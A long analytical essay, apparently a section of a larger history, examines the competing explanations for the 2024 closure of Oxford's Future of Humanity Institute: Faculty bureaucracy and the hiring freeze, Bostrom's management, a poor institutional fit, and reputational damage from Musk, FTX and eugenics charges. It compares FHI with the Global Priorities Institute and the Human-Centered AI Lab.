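In his history of the final years, Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He writes that FHI's flexible, fast-moving approach did not work well with the rigid rules and slow decisions of the organisation around it. He then moves directly from the 308 emails to the freeze, the loss of researchers and the end of the contracts. Taken alone, this part of the report suggests that the Faculty caused the institute's closure.

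Rigid rules and slow decisions can explain why a grant took so long to reach FHI's account, but they explain the freeze much less well, because somebody had to decide to impose it. Sandberg uses "suffocation" for both the slow bureaucracy and this decision, without distinguishing them.

Sandberg gives a milder explanation in his chapter on the institute's growth, where he attributes the unspent part of the 2018 grant partly to "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring". This is close to the reason Bostrom says Oxford gave him for the closure, a lack of "operational bandwidth". Sandberg had no obvious motive to help Oxford's case, so his remark is fairly good evidence that the Faculty's office was overstretched, at least before the freeze.

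### What FHI got wrong

About forty pages later, under the heading "Where we failed", the first mistake Sandberg lists is that FHI did not invest enough in "university politics and sociality" to build a stable, long-term relationship with the Faculty. He says a group inside a larger organisation has to maintain its place there. The two sides' incentives must be aligned, and both must recognise that they are.

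He doesn't say whether FHI's and the Faculty's incentives were ever aligned. There is reason to doubt it. FHI's growth brought the Faculty paperwork but no money for its own philosophers. The Faculty could share in FHI's prestige only if it thought the institute's research was worth being proud of. More lunches with the philosophers might have improved the mood without changing these incentives.

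Sandberg also admits that FHI several times made "serious missteps" in communicating with other parts of the university because staff misjudged how people would receive a message. He recommends finding friendly local "translators and bridgebuilders".

He gives no examples. FHI's attempt to have Open Philanthropy ask the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy fits the description well, since staff evidently expected a better reception than they got. Bostrom's January 2023 apology might also fit, although he addressed it to the public.

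FHI once had a bridgebuilder in Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Sandberg praises him as "our very capable administrator" for his part in founding the Cambridge centre, but does not mention his work with the Faculty. A future founder would have learned more from an account of that work than from the report's general advice.

The third failure was organisational. Sandberg writes that an informal structure stops working beyond a certain size and has to give way gradually to a more formal one. He thinks this change is hard to make without either "administrative sclerosis" or a lack of delegation, and that FHI "somewhat failed". Owen Cotton-Barratt had made the complaint more sharply in 2021, writing that Bostrom delegated badly. Sandberg doesn't mention Bostrom here and writes "we" throughout. This is generous to a friend and former housemate, but it leaves open who was responsible for looking after the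 relationship.

All three admissions assume that the Faculty had some choice about how to treat FHI. If Faculty staff had only been applying fixed rules, better politics would have achieved little. Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience suggests that they did have room to be helpful, and the freeze was also a choice, since exceptions to it were negotiated. Sandberg's account of FHI's failures therefore probably explains the freeze better than his account of suffocation does, though he never connects them. FHI's failures could explain why the Faculty lost patience with it, but he offers no argument about whether the Faculty was right to respond as it did.

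### Advice to the next founder

Sandberg then lists FHI's defining features for anyone who wants to start a similar institute. Some, such as valuing intellectual honesty and hiring people interested in other disciplines, have little to do with the conflict, but several others probably made it worse.

FHI gave "structure, process, plans, and hierarchy" minimal weight. It held very few organisational or planning meetings, and most of its meetings were for discussing ideas. Sandberg concedes that this approach sometimes backfired, and that flexible structure is better than little structure.

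This arrangement suited researchers but made it harder to work with a host that needed forms in advance. An institute that rarely plans as a group tends to find out late that it needs a contract, a visa or a risk assessment, so its requests reach the Faculty's office as emergencies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings were useful largely because they gave the Faculty advance notice of FHI's plans.

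Sandberg also recommends tolerating eccentrics and creating a "protective bubble" to shield them from the university's bureaucracy. At FHI, the operations staff had to handle the paperwork the university still required, so researchers had little reason to learn the rules. The bubble also kept researchers away from the Faculty's philosophers. According to Ough, FHI's researchers did not have to teach, so they missed one of the ordinary ways academics in the same faculty get to know each other.

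Sandberg adds a bracketed warning to this item: "but do not ignore institutional politics!" A few lines later, he lists "organizational politics" among the things that FHI deliberately played down, along with credentials and mainstream acceptance. He may mean competition for position inside the institute in one case and relations with the university in the other. Even so, a group that selects people for their indifference to politics will have trouble finding a member to handle it.

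Readers objected most to the recommendation of short contracts. Sandberg favours them because Oxford could hardly ever dismiss anyone, and the only side effect he mentions is a benefit, that they put off "careerists".

The philosopher Richard Chappell disagreed in the online discussion of the final report. He accepted that short contracts are useful for trying out junior researchers. But he thought they also shut out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who might have a lot to contribute but would never leave a tenured post for a temporary one. He added that refusing to gamble with their careers doesn't make such people careerists in any bad sense.

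Chappell's point about research also applies to FHI's troubles with the Faculty. Academics who had spent fifteen years in other departments would have known how faculties work, and the philosophers might have listened to them. Short contracts were not the only obstacle to hiring such people, and FHI kept a few senior researchers for well over a decade. But below them it depended heavily on young people who would soon leave and had little reason to spend years getting to know the Faculty.

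Another commenter worried that short contracts harm people's mental health, and suggested that future founders might do better to set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security. Sandberg's reasoning supports this, because an employer who can dismiss people has much less need for fixed-term contracts.

He is more critical of the contracts in his personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, where he says they were "not great career-wise" and "really bit us once we could not hire". He still thinks they kept opportunists away. The essay is the better guide on this point, because a founder who read only the final report would not learn that the contracts made the hiring freeze so destructive.

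Sandberg's advice on money is easier to accept. He concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than "big funding". FHI's largest grant, £13.3m, left it free to choose its topics but was large and short-term. A smaller sum spread over ten years would have put less strain on the Faculty's office, though few directors would have turned down the larger grant for that reason.

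Sandberg also quotes an unnamed member of FHI who doubts that anyone could copy the institute from a template. The member thinks FHI's "secret sauce" was its people and intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied the organisational structure without them would be creating a cargo cult. That is probably true of the research, but the people and culture did not protect the institute from closure. FHI had both in 2019, when its staff were already worried about administrative difficulties.

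### What Sandberg leaves out

Sandberg gives no reason for the freeze in the final report. He doesn't say whether the Faculty gave one, whether FHI asked for one, or what the institute would have had to do to end the freeze. He quotes nobody from the Faculty and mentions none of its complaints, such as the trips without risk assessments. He also doesn't mention the review of early 2022 or the plans to move FHI to another part of Oxford.

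The report also omits the 1996 email, Bostrom's apology, the investigation and the suspension. Its photographs include one of Sandberg on a panel in February 2023 and another of him with the astronomer Martin Rees that April. Oxford was investigating Bostrom, FHI's director, when both were taken, but neither the captions nor the text indicates that anything unusual was happening.

Sandberg mentions Cotton-Barratt many times, as the leader of the Research Scholars Programme and the author of several papers, but leaves out his resignation and his letter. He writes only that the freeze led to the loss of "lead researchers" and many junior ones. This makes the departures look like a result of the Faculty's decision alone, when at least one senior researcher had also criticised how Bostrom ran the institute.

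Sandberg knew about the email, since he had posted Bostrom's apology on Twitter. He has not explained why he left it out of the report. He may have thought it had nothing to do with the closure, wanted to protect a friend, or felt that a confidential staff matter had no place in a history of the institute's ideas. The omission is only weak evidence that the email was irrelevant, because he also left out the letter and the review, which plainly concerned FHI's relations with the Faculty.

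Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and a friend of Sandberg's, wrote in a blog post of 19 April 2024 that the three short paragraphs on FHI's failings were "hardly the full story". He had no inside knowledge, but he offered a guess based on his own temperament. To someone who thinks like FHI's researchers, reducing the risk of catastrophe by even one part in a million seems so obviously important that justifying the work by ordinary academic standards feels almost perverse. Such a person may start to ignore some of academia's rituals, and if this goes on long enough and nobody intervenes, relations with the rest of the university will probably collapse.

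Häggström's guess fits Sandberg's first two admissions and helps explain them. FHI's staff could have neglected the Faculty without contempt for it, because every hour spent on university politics seemed to take time from far more important work.

### The fish and the reef

Sandberg never directly asks in the final report why FHI closed. He does in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, which he wrote on the day he handed in his laptop. There he blames a poor fit with Oxford's administrative culture and compares the university to a coral reef, where a fish that has outgrown its hole either becomes vulnerable to predators or has to enlarge the hole, which upsets the neighbours.

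The comparison makes the Faculty look less at fault than "suffocation" did, because a reef doesn't intend to harm a fish and the structure that trapped FHI had also sheltered it while it was small. It also puts some of the responsibility on FHI, which had chosen to grow. But it makes the outcome look more natural than it was, since people at Oxford decided to stop FHI from hiring. Sandberg also doesn't say who the predators were.

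The essay may also help explain why FHI was so slow to organise itself. Sandberg describes how successful movements decay as poseurs and parasites push out the original members, "or worse, they mutate into curators, gatekeepers and administrators". He says FHI did none of that. Someone who sees administration as a sign of decline will be reluctant to add more of it, even at an institute of 40 people that badly needs it.

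He does suspect that FHI's members developed a shared model of the world that needed "more constant challenge", and he hopes for more institutes like it, with views that differ from one institute to another. He is talking about research, and doesn't connect this with the Faculty. But people who mostly talk to colleagues with the same assumptions can easily misjudge how a message will sound to anyone else, and he says FHI made that mistake several times with the university.

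## Who was at fault: the competing accounts

People who knew FHI have blamed its end on a hostile or rigid Faculty, on Bostrom's management, on a poor fit between the institute and its host, and on its reputation. Most of them cite more than one of these causes and disagree mainly about how much each mattered.

### The Faculty

Bostrom has called FHI's end "death by bureaucracy". According to Cherwell, he also complained of a "pressure to conform". He told Ough that the situation with the Faculty had been "intolerable", though he spoke gently about its staff. Sandberg, who wrote of suffocation, largely agrees, as do the former FHI staff who believe Oxford meant the freeze to stifle their work.

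This account accuses the Faculty both of rigidity, which would have caused any institute the same trouble, and of hostility towards FHI in particular. There is plenty of evidence of rigidity, mostly over petty matters. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of a blog FHI's staff helped to start, had heard that officials told the institute to remove some plants because the university could not commit to watering them. The story is hearsay, but it would have been easy to believe for people who had exchanged 308 emails over one small grant.

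Hostility is harder to establish and matters more, because slow paperwork alone would not have closed FHI. The best evidence for it is the freeze on fundraising. Richard Chappell, the philosopher who objected to FHI's short contracts, thought the freeze sounded "extremely unusual" and hoped to learn the reasons for such institutional hostility. Another commenter thought such an unusual step pointed to problems at FHI, and asked what they could have been and why nobody could resolve them in the next two or three years. Without the Faculty's reasons, the freeze is consistent with either reading.

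Bostrom's complaint about conformity has some support, since FHI had to let panels that included outside philosophers judge its job candidates. But his researchers did not have to teach, and after the 2018 grant they could largely choose their own topics. The incidents that former staff describe concern contracts, money and procedures, and none involves the Faculty asking anyone to drop a question or change a conclusion.

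There is also no good evidence of a motive. The former employee who suspected jealousy reasoned that academic status is often zero-sum, so FHI's fame would have reduced the philosophers' own standing. That is possible, but the Faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), where Will MacAskill, one of the best-known effective altruists, worked, and GPI kept hiring after FHI had to stop.

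Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed relations with the Faculty in the early 2010s, thinks Oxford's administration was not good and behaved very badly at points, but was not far from what one should expect of a thousand-year-old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to put his institute there, and benefited from its name, especially in the early days. So Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom should either have worked out how to operate within the university's constraints or taken FHI elsewhere.

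This answers the charge of rigidity well but the charge of hostility less well, because a large old university can be slow without stopping one institute from hiring or raising money. Ó hÉigeartaigh partly allows for this, comparing the later relationship to a failing marriage in which each side saw everything the other did in the worst light. He thinks this contributed to bad behaviour on both sides.

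Bostrom's own view was also more mixed than "death by bureaucracy" suggests. Some weeks before the closure, the forum post *barkbellowroar's quick takes* noted that he had changed the biography on his website. He now wrote that FHI had "basically served out its purpose" because many other organisations supported such work, and only then added, in brackets, that the Faculty's bureaucracy had become "increasingly stifling". FHI's closing message, which BioEdge quoted in *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, likewise said that AI companies, governments and universities were pursuing topics once confined to the margins of one philosophy department.

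Sandberg disagreed, writing that FHI closed before its time and could have achieved far more. Bostrom may have been making the best of a decision the Faculty had already made. He may also have lost interest in running an institute, since he told Ough that he was now "a free man" and had had his fill of academia. If so, the four years of conflict may have been part of the reason.

### Bostrom's management

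A commenter trying to guess why FHI had closed suggested causes including Oxford's fear for its reputation, jealous philosophers, a parasitic bureaucracy that wanted FHI's money, and "garden variety incompetence". In reply, Ó hÉigeartaigh chose the last of these and applied it to Bostrom's handling of the Faculty, which he expected was the single biggest contributor to the outcome. He later said that he had borrowed the phrase out of frustration with a story in which FHI was good and the university was bad, and that he would normally have put it less bluntly, but he stood by the claim.

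Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI about nine years before it closed, but he wrote that even in 2022 he was working with Oxford to try to find solutions, so he had some direct knowledge of the later period. He didn't say what the solutions were or why they failed. He thought Bostrom had begun with "a pretty sweet setup", with enough influence to do something unusual and people around him working extremely hard to make it happen. Ó hÉigeartaigh had lacked that influence in his later job at Cambridge, which he admitted added to his frustration.

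Others close to FHI shared parts of his view. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar complaint in his 2021 resignation letter. Ough, who interviewed many insiders, writes in the magazine version of his account that they regarded the institute as "needlessly difficult to deal with", perhaps to its own ruin. His portrait of Bostrom is otherwise admiring.

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar and now a critic of the institute, told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs that something was wrong. She compared this to a brain ignoring the body's signals of stress. She said stubbornness might be desirable in a philosopher, but perhaps not in the head of an institute that had to navigate a "deeply political" landscape.

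Cremer also thinks much of FHI's research was poor and perhaps even harmful. She objects to dividing existential risk into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that make all of these dangers worse. According to Ough, FHI's usual reply was that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to produce quick results, especially at a small institute. Cremer's judgement of Bostrom's leadership is therefore part of a wider disagreement with FHI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks much better of the research, also criticises Bostrom for being stubborn.

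The word "autocratic" is hard to reconcile with some of the other complaints. Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom communicated too little, and jtm, a researcher who joined in 2021, complained of a lack of management. Group leaders could run their programmes much as they liked. The descriptions are compatible if Bostrom kept control of certain decisions and neglected the rest. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, remembers him insisting on particular fonts and cups. Relations with the Faculty would have suffered either way, because Bostrom gave them little time and left no one else free to settle disputes.

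Bad management doesn't easily explain the timing. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI was already ignoring procedures and feuding with the Faculty's head of administration when he arrived in 2011, yet the freeze came nine years later. Something else must have changed, such as the size of the institute, the leadership of the Faculty, or both sides' patience. Bad management also doesn't explain why Oxford chose such a drastic remedy. If officials thought the director was the problem, they could have asked him to appoint a deputy with real authority. They may have done so, since an anonymous critic claimed the freeze was to last until FHI fixed its administrative problems, but neither side has described such a request.

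### Habryka's defence of Bostrom

Oliver Habryka, who had opposed calls for Bostrom to resign in 2023, replied to Ó hÉigeartaigh. He agreed that Bostrom had probably made many mistakes with the university, since this kind of conflict tends to force people into visible errors. But he thought it mattered more that FHI had kept its independence under great pressure and continued to produce important ideas. He couldn't think of another institution in a similar position that had done so for as long. He was inclined to count FHI as a success and said he would be very surprised if incompetence turned out to be the explanation.

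Habryka contrasted FHI with the two centres at Cambridge where Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He thought they had made the opposite choice and suffered for it. Other organisations, he wrote, had given in to such pressures and become "a hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas". He gave no examples, and another commenter criticised him for making such a harsh accusation without evidence. Habryka replied that people demand far more justification for criticism than for praise.

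Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the comparison was unfair because he never had Bostrom's freedom. He was not a professor when he went to Cambridge, and a board of senior academics, most of whom did not work in the field, was already in place. In 2015 he spoke to Bostrom about resigning, and Bostrom persuaded him to stay.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main reply was that Habryka had conflated defending intellectual independence with following a host's administrative procedures and staying on good terms with the people who ran them. He agreed that Bostrom had been right to defend FHI's intellectual independence, even when this caused difficulties. In his view, the other two sometimes overlapped with it, but often only slightly. For example, a rule limiting whom FHI could hire affected its research, but a risk assessment before a trip did not.

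This distinction answers much of Habryka's defence. To show that Bostrom's conduct towards the Faculty protected FHI's research, Habryka would need a case where filling in a form or warning an official would have damaged that research. The hiring disputes are the best candidates, since FHI wanted people whom the Faculty's panels might not have understood. The reprimands over email accounts and the forgotten SIM card are much less convincing examples.

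Habryka may still be right about temperament. A more accommodating director might have followed the travel rules but also accepted advice to publish more conventional papers or hire more conventional people. Ó hÉigeartaigh wishes Bostrom had been more selective, but people may not always be able to choose what they are stubborn about.

Later in the exchange, after talking privately with other people who had worked at FHI, Habryka conceded part of the argument. He still thought the university had done some things that seemed unreasonable. But he had become more sympathetic to the view that people were rewriting history to make the university a "boogeyman", and that a lack of empathy and practicality towards Oxford had harmed both the university and FHI. He did not withdraw his praise for Bostrom's leadership. His concession deserves some weight because he had defended the opposite position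 before these conversations. He didn't name the people he spoke to, so readers can't tell how many there were or when they worked at FHI.

Carrick Flynn, who had dealt with the Faculty for FHI after Ó hÉigeartaigh left, disagreed with him about who was to blame. Flynn did not say exactly how he would divide the blame, but he wrote of Oxford's "shockingly harsh winds" and of hostile social dynamics. He compared the job to being caught between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder. Presumably one was Oxford and the other was FHI, or Bostrom, which would mean that Flynn did not find the institute easy to work for either. He also urged people to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously, even when weighed against Flynn's own three and a half years of experience.

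The two men may both be describing what they saw. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI from 2011 to about 2015, when the institute was small and the Faculty's head of administration was willing to help. Flynn was there by 2017 and probably stayed until about 2020. In that period FHI roughly doubled in size and Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. Several staff say relations got worse after he became chair. An approach that worked for Ó hÉigeartaigh could have failed for Flynn, partly because of years of earlier quarrels.

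### An institute that outgrew its host

On a third view, FHI and the Faculty were so badly matched that growth would have caused a crisis under almost any leadership. Sandberg compares FHI to a fish too big for its hole in the reef, and Ough calls the two bodies "an increasingly unwieldy" pairing. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter who told the story of the plants had heard that the trouble came largely from FHI's attempt to expand through the governance team and the Research Scholars Programme. Both involved hiring many junior people, which, by this account, the university dislikes. Another participant called this misleading, or at best a small part of the story, but did not say what the rest was.

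The dates favour this view over either of the first two on its own. FHI survived for more than a decade with the same director in the same Faculty, and the freeze came within about two years of its biggest grant and its two new programmes for young researchers. Staff turnover calculations also suggest that FHI created far more hiring work than the philosophers did, regardless of how anyone behaved.

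Former staff and their friends also argued online about whether FHI had brought prestige to Oxford or taken it. One commenter thought FHI's work would outlast nearly all of the academic philosophy that prestigious universities produce. Another replied that influence differs from prestige, since people can adopt an idea without knowing where it came from. A third pointed out that an ordinary philosophy faculty would consider a list of FHI's best-known papers short for nearly two decades of work. Someone else suggested that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige early on and later added more to it than it had gained.

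That last suggestion seems about right for the university as a whole, but the benefit may not have gone to the Faculty. Bostrom's fame would have impressed donors, officials and AI companies, but a philosophy faculty competes for students and staff with other philosophy faculties, whose members mostly judge it by its journal articles.

Some people also doubted that all of FHI's work belonged in a university. One commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford, saying that the line between research and activism had become blurred by the end. The commenter cited an FHI paper that proposed a national institute for biological security in Britain, though they agreed with the proposal. Someone replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial, and suspected that academics would be more sceptical of FHI's other topics.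 This reply is persuasive for Oxford in general, but a philosophy faculty might still have wondered why it was administering a biosecurity team. Nobody has reported that the faculty raised this objection.

Toby Ord said at the wake that FHI's end was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed, which also fits this view. He did not list the causes, at least in Ough's account. He was also giving a eulogy to colleagues who disagreed about them, and by using that word he avoided choosing between them.

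The closure was probably not overdetermined in the strict sense. The freeze and the short contracts were together enough to close FHI, as the earlier arithmetic shows. The other misfortunes, including the loss of the governance team and Bostrom's suspension, would probably not have closed an institute that could still hire. If Oxford had lifted the freeze in 2021, FHI would have had money and a good supply of applicants. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the decision to keep the freeze. Ord's word "overdetermined" may describe that decision better, since the workload, the quarrels and Bostrom's neglect of the Faculty could each have pushed officials towards it.

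The mismatch also doesn't explain why Oxford closed FHI when it did. By late 2023 the institute had perhaps five to ten people, so its size was no longer a problem. If the Faculty had objected only to FHI's size, it could have kept a few senior researchers and asked them not to expand. Relations had been bad for years by then, so the conflict was about more than size.

This account is also open to the moral objection that it makes the closure sound as if nobody was responsible. Some people chose to expand FHI without expanding its administration to match, and others chose to respond with a freeze. A poor fit made conflict likely, but both sides had several years to handle it differently.

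### Musk, FTX and the charge of eugenics

The fourth account is that FHI had become an embarrassment to Oxford because of its friends, its ideas or both. Newspapers encouraged this reading. Ough cites a Guardian headline that described Bostrom as an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", and the local paper, the Oxford Times, ran a similar headline, *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.

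Musk gave FHI relatively little money. According to Cherwell, he gave £1m in 2015 for research on AI. FHI's researchers won $1.8m that year, then worth a little over £1m, from the Future of Life Institute, whose grants Musk was funding, so this was probably the same money. Open Philanthropy granted about fifteen times as much in 2017 and 2018. Ough calls Musk's gift the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, and says critics later used his enthusiasm against the institute.

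FHI was open about the connection, naming Musk in the headline of its own announcement in July 2015. He was then best known for electric cars and rockets, and became much more divisive later. If Oxford had been worried about him, it is odd that it accepted the money and then let FHI grow for another five years. No former staff member or Oxford official quoted by Ough mentions Musk as a reason for the freeze or the closure.

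Sam Bankman-Fried did more obvious damage. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed amid fraud in November 2022 (Ough says October). Ough writes that during the preceding summer it seemed as if every other person at Trajan House, including FHI's staff, was travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning to give away large sums for longtermist causes. Lewis Hammond of FHI remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

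Ough says one can "imagine the disgruntlement" in the Ryle Room, the philosophers' common territory, when the scandal broke. That is a reasonable guess, but he quotes no disgruntled philosopher. The collapse came about two years after the freeze and several months after the Faculty's review of FHI, so it could have influenced only the final decision. It may have done so, because it linked an institute that already had few friends in Oxford to a notorious fraud. No published document or statement from Oxford connects the collapse to the decision.

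Émile Torres, the critic who found Bostrom's 1996 email, called the thinking behind FHI a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids", and the Guardian reported the accusation soon after the closure. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children, and governments forcibly sterilised many people to that end. Torres and other critics think longtermists have revived this ambition on a larger scale, because they hope for a future of technologically improved beings and attach great importance to intelligence.

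Some of FHI's history supports the critics. Its first major subject was human enhancement, and both Bostrom and Sandberg came from the transhumanist movement, which seeks to improve human bodies and minds through technology. In an early paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the possible dangers, meaning that society might suffer if less intellectually talented people had more children. He thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before it had much effect. For many readers, the 1996 email and his apology for it confirmed the critics' view.

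FHI's defenders reply that the enhancement Bostrom favours would be left to individuals and parents, whereas the crimes of eugenics depended on state coercion. A critic can answer that private choices may produce a similar result if parents feel pressure to make them. Both sides have a point, but the argument applies to only part of FHI's work. By the early 2010s its staff had largely stopped working on enhancement, and most of their later research concerned disasters that would kill people regardless of their abilities.

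There is very little evidence that Oxford acted on this charge. In 2023 the university and the Faculty investigated Bostrom over the email, but by the available accounts the inquiry concerned his views on race and the sincerity of his apology, not longtermism. When Oxford closed FHI, it praised the institute's contribution and said that others at the university would probably continue the work, which would be odd if it considered the research eugenic.

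The Faculty had also known about the interest in enhancement from the start. It appointed Sandberg in 2005, when enhancement was FHI's main subject, and it housed Julian Savulescu's Uehiro Centre, which worked on similar questions and outlived FHI. So the charge doesn't explain why the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring in 2020, though it helps explain why the press treated the closure as a scandal, and perhaps why few people in Oxford defended the institute in public.

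### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI offers the best test of these accounts because it belonged to the same Faculty as FHI, used the same offices, took money from the same foundation and asked similar questions about the long-term future. In the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, one commenter called it the closest thing to FHI still in Oxford and thought many of its papers could have come from either institute. Ough pointed out that GPI had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy.

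The Global Priorities Institute also closed at the end of July 2025, seven years after it was founded and about fifteen months after FHI. Its closing notice lists its publications but includes no thanks, blame or reason for the decision.

In GPI's last years, its outgoing director, an economist, wrote online that she was resigning for personal reasons and that a colleague, Adam Bales, would take over temporarily. She said that funding was "not as free as it was previously", but denied that money had driven a recent decision to run a fellowship programme less often. She also expected GPI to have most of its influence through researchers at other universities. The closure might have resulted from a shortage of money, the loss of a director, trouble with Oxford, or a belief that the field could now manage without a central institute. Nothing published so far is enough to establish which.

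Barkbellowroar saw the closure as the end of effective altruism's presence at Oxford University and a significant change after FTX. Others replied that several related groups still worked in the city, including an AI governance group at the Oxford Martin School. Barkbellowroar answered that some former FHI people had joined that group, but it was not directly affiliated with effective altruism. Two closures more than a year apart may suggest a policy, but they don't establish one.

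One part of GPI's history counts against the reputational account. After earlier support in February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for GPI's operational costs, to be paid partly through Oxford. Even after FTX collapsed, then, Oxford seems to have been willing to take money from effective altruism's largest funder for an institute that effective altruists admired, while FHI still could not raise funds. The freeze can't have been an objection to the donor, and it probably wasn't an objection to longtermism either.

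The comparison also weakens the claim that the Faculty was too rigid or too hostile to house any institute of this kind. GPI's founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an established Oxford philosophy professor, and her researchers published steadily in leading journals and held 20 academic workshops. They worked on questions as strange as any at FHI, including infinite populations and the moral status of digital minds, but usually presented their results in a form other philosophers could assess. GPI also had outside money for its operations, some of it through the charity Effective Ventures. FHI got similar help only in late 2021, after the freeze had begun.

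These differences support both the critics of Bostrom's management and those who blame a poor fit. But they don't show how much each factor mattered, because GPI differed from FHI in leadership, publications and past relations with the Faculty's office all at once. GPI's closure also limits its value as a model. FHI lasted nineteen years in the Faculty, nearly three times as long as GPI.

### The Human-Centered AI Lab

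Ough says that Oxford announced another body with an interest in the future of AI within four months of FHI's closure. Daily Nous reported it in *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford* (2024) on 6 September, nearly five months after the closure, so the university may have announced it some weeks earlier.

The new lab had much in common with FHI. In *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, Oxford's Humanities Division promised "a vibrant community for big-picture thinking", and for almost two decades FHI had described its subject as big-picture questions. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace the institute, with entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. If he is right, the university's stated reason for closing FHI, a lack of "operational bandwidth", looks like an excuse.

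But the lab would have needed much less of the Faculty's time. The Faculty of Philosophy's notice, *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, named Philipp Koralus as the lab's leader and the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. Koralus already worked at Oxford, where he has been for 11 years according to the HAI Lab, so the Faculty did not have to recruit from outside. The Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, endowed the professorship and gave the lab its founding support, according to the University of Oxford. An endowed chair is close to the kind of post Bostrom had caricatured, one that the Faculty fills and then need not think about for decades.

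The HAI Lab also offers little paid work. It tells applicants on its recruitment page that the listed positions are unpaid and that anyone who needs money must find it elsewhere. Unpaid members need some supervision, but they don't add salaries to pay or expiring contracts to manage. The lab may have adopted this rule after it was founded, so its original plans could have been more ambitious.

| | FHI | GPI | Human-Centered AI Lab |
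|---|---|---|---|
| Years at Oxford | 2005–2024 | 2018–2025 | Since 2024 |
| Founding director | Nick Bostrom | Hilary Greaves | Philipp Koralus |
| Important funder | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Cosmos Institute |
| Main aim | Research on humanity's long-term prospects | Academic research on how to do the most good | Turning philosophical ideas into software |

Like the lab, FHI had outside money, which paid for its staff, but it lacked an arrangement that the Faculty's office could run with little effort. The lab therefore shows that Oxford was willing to house ambitious work on AI, but it is weaker evidence against the "operational bandwidth" explanation than its timing suggests.

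Ough's idea of a replacement is also uncertain. Universities usually take many months to negotiate an endowed professorship, so Oxford may have been discussing this one before the Faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts. The two decisions could have been connected, or different people could have made them for different reasons. The case for bad faith would be stronger if Oxford had refused to let FHI continue as a few senior researchers with secure funding and no hiring programme. Neither Bostrom nor his colleagues have said publicly that they asked for that.
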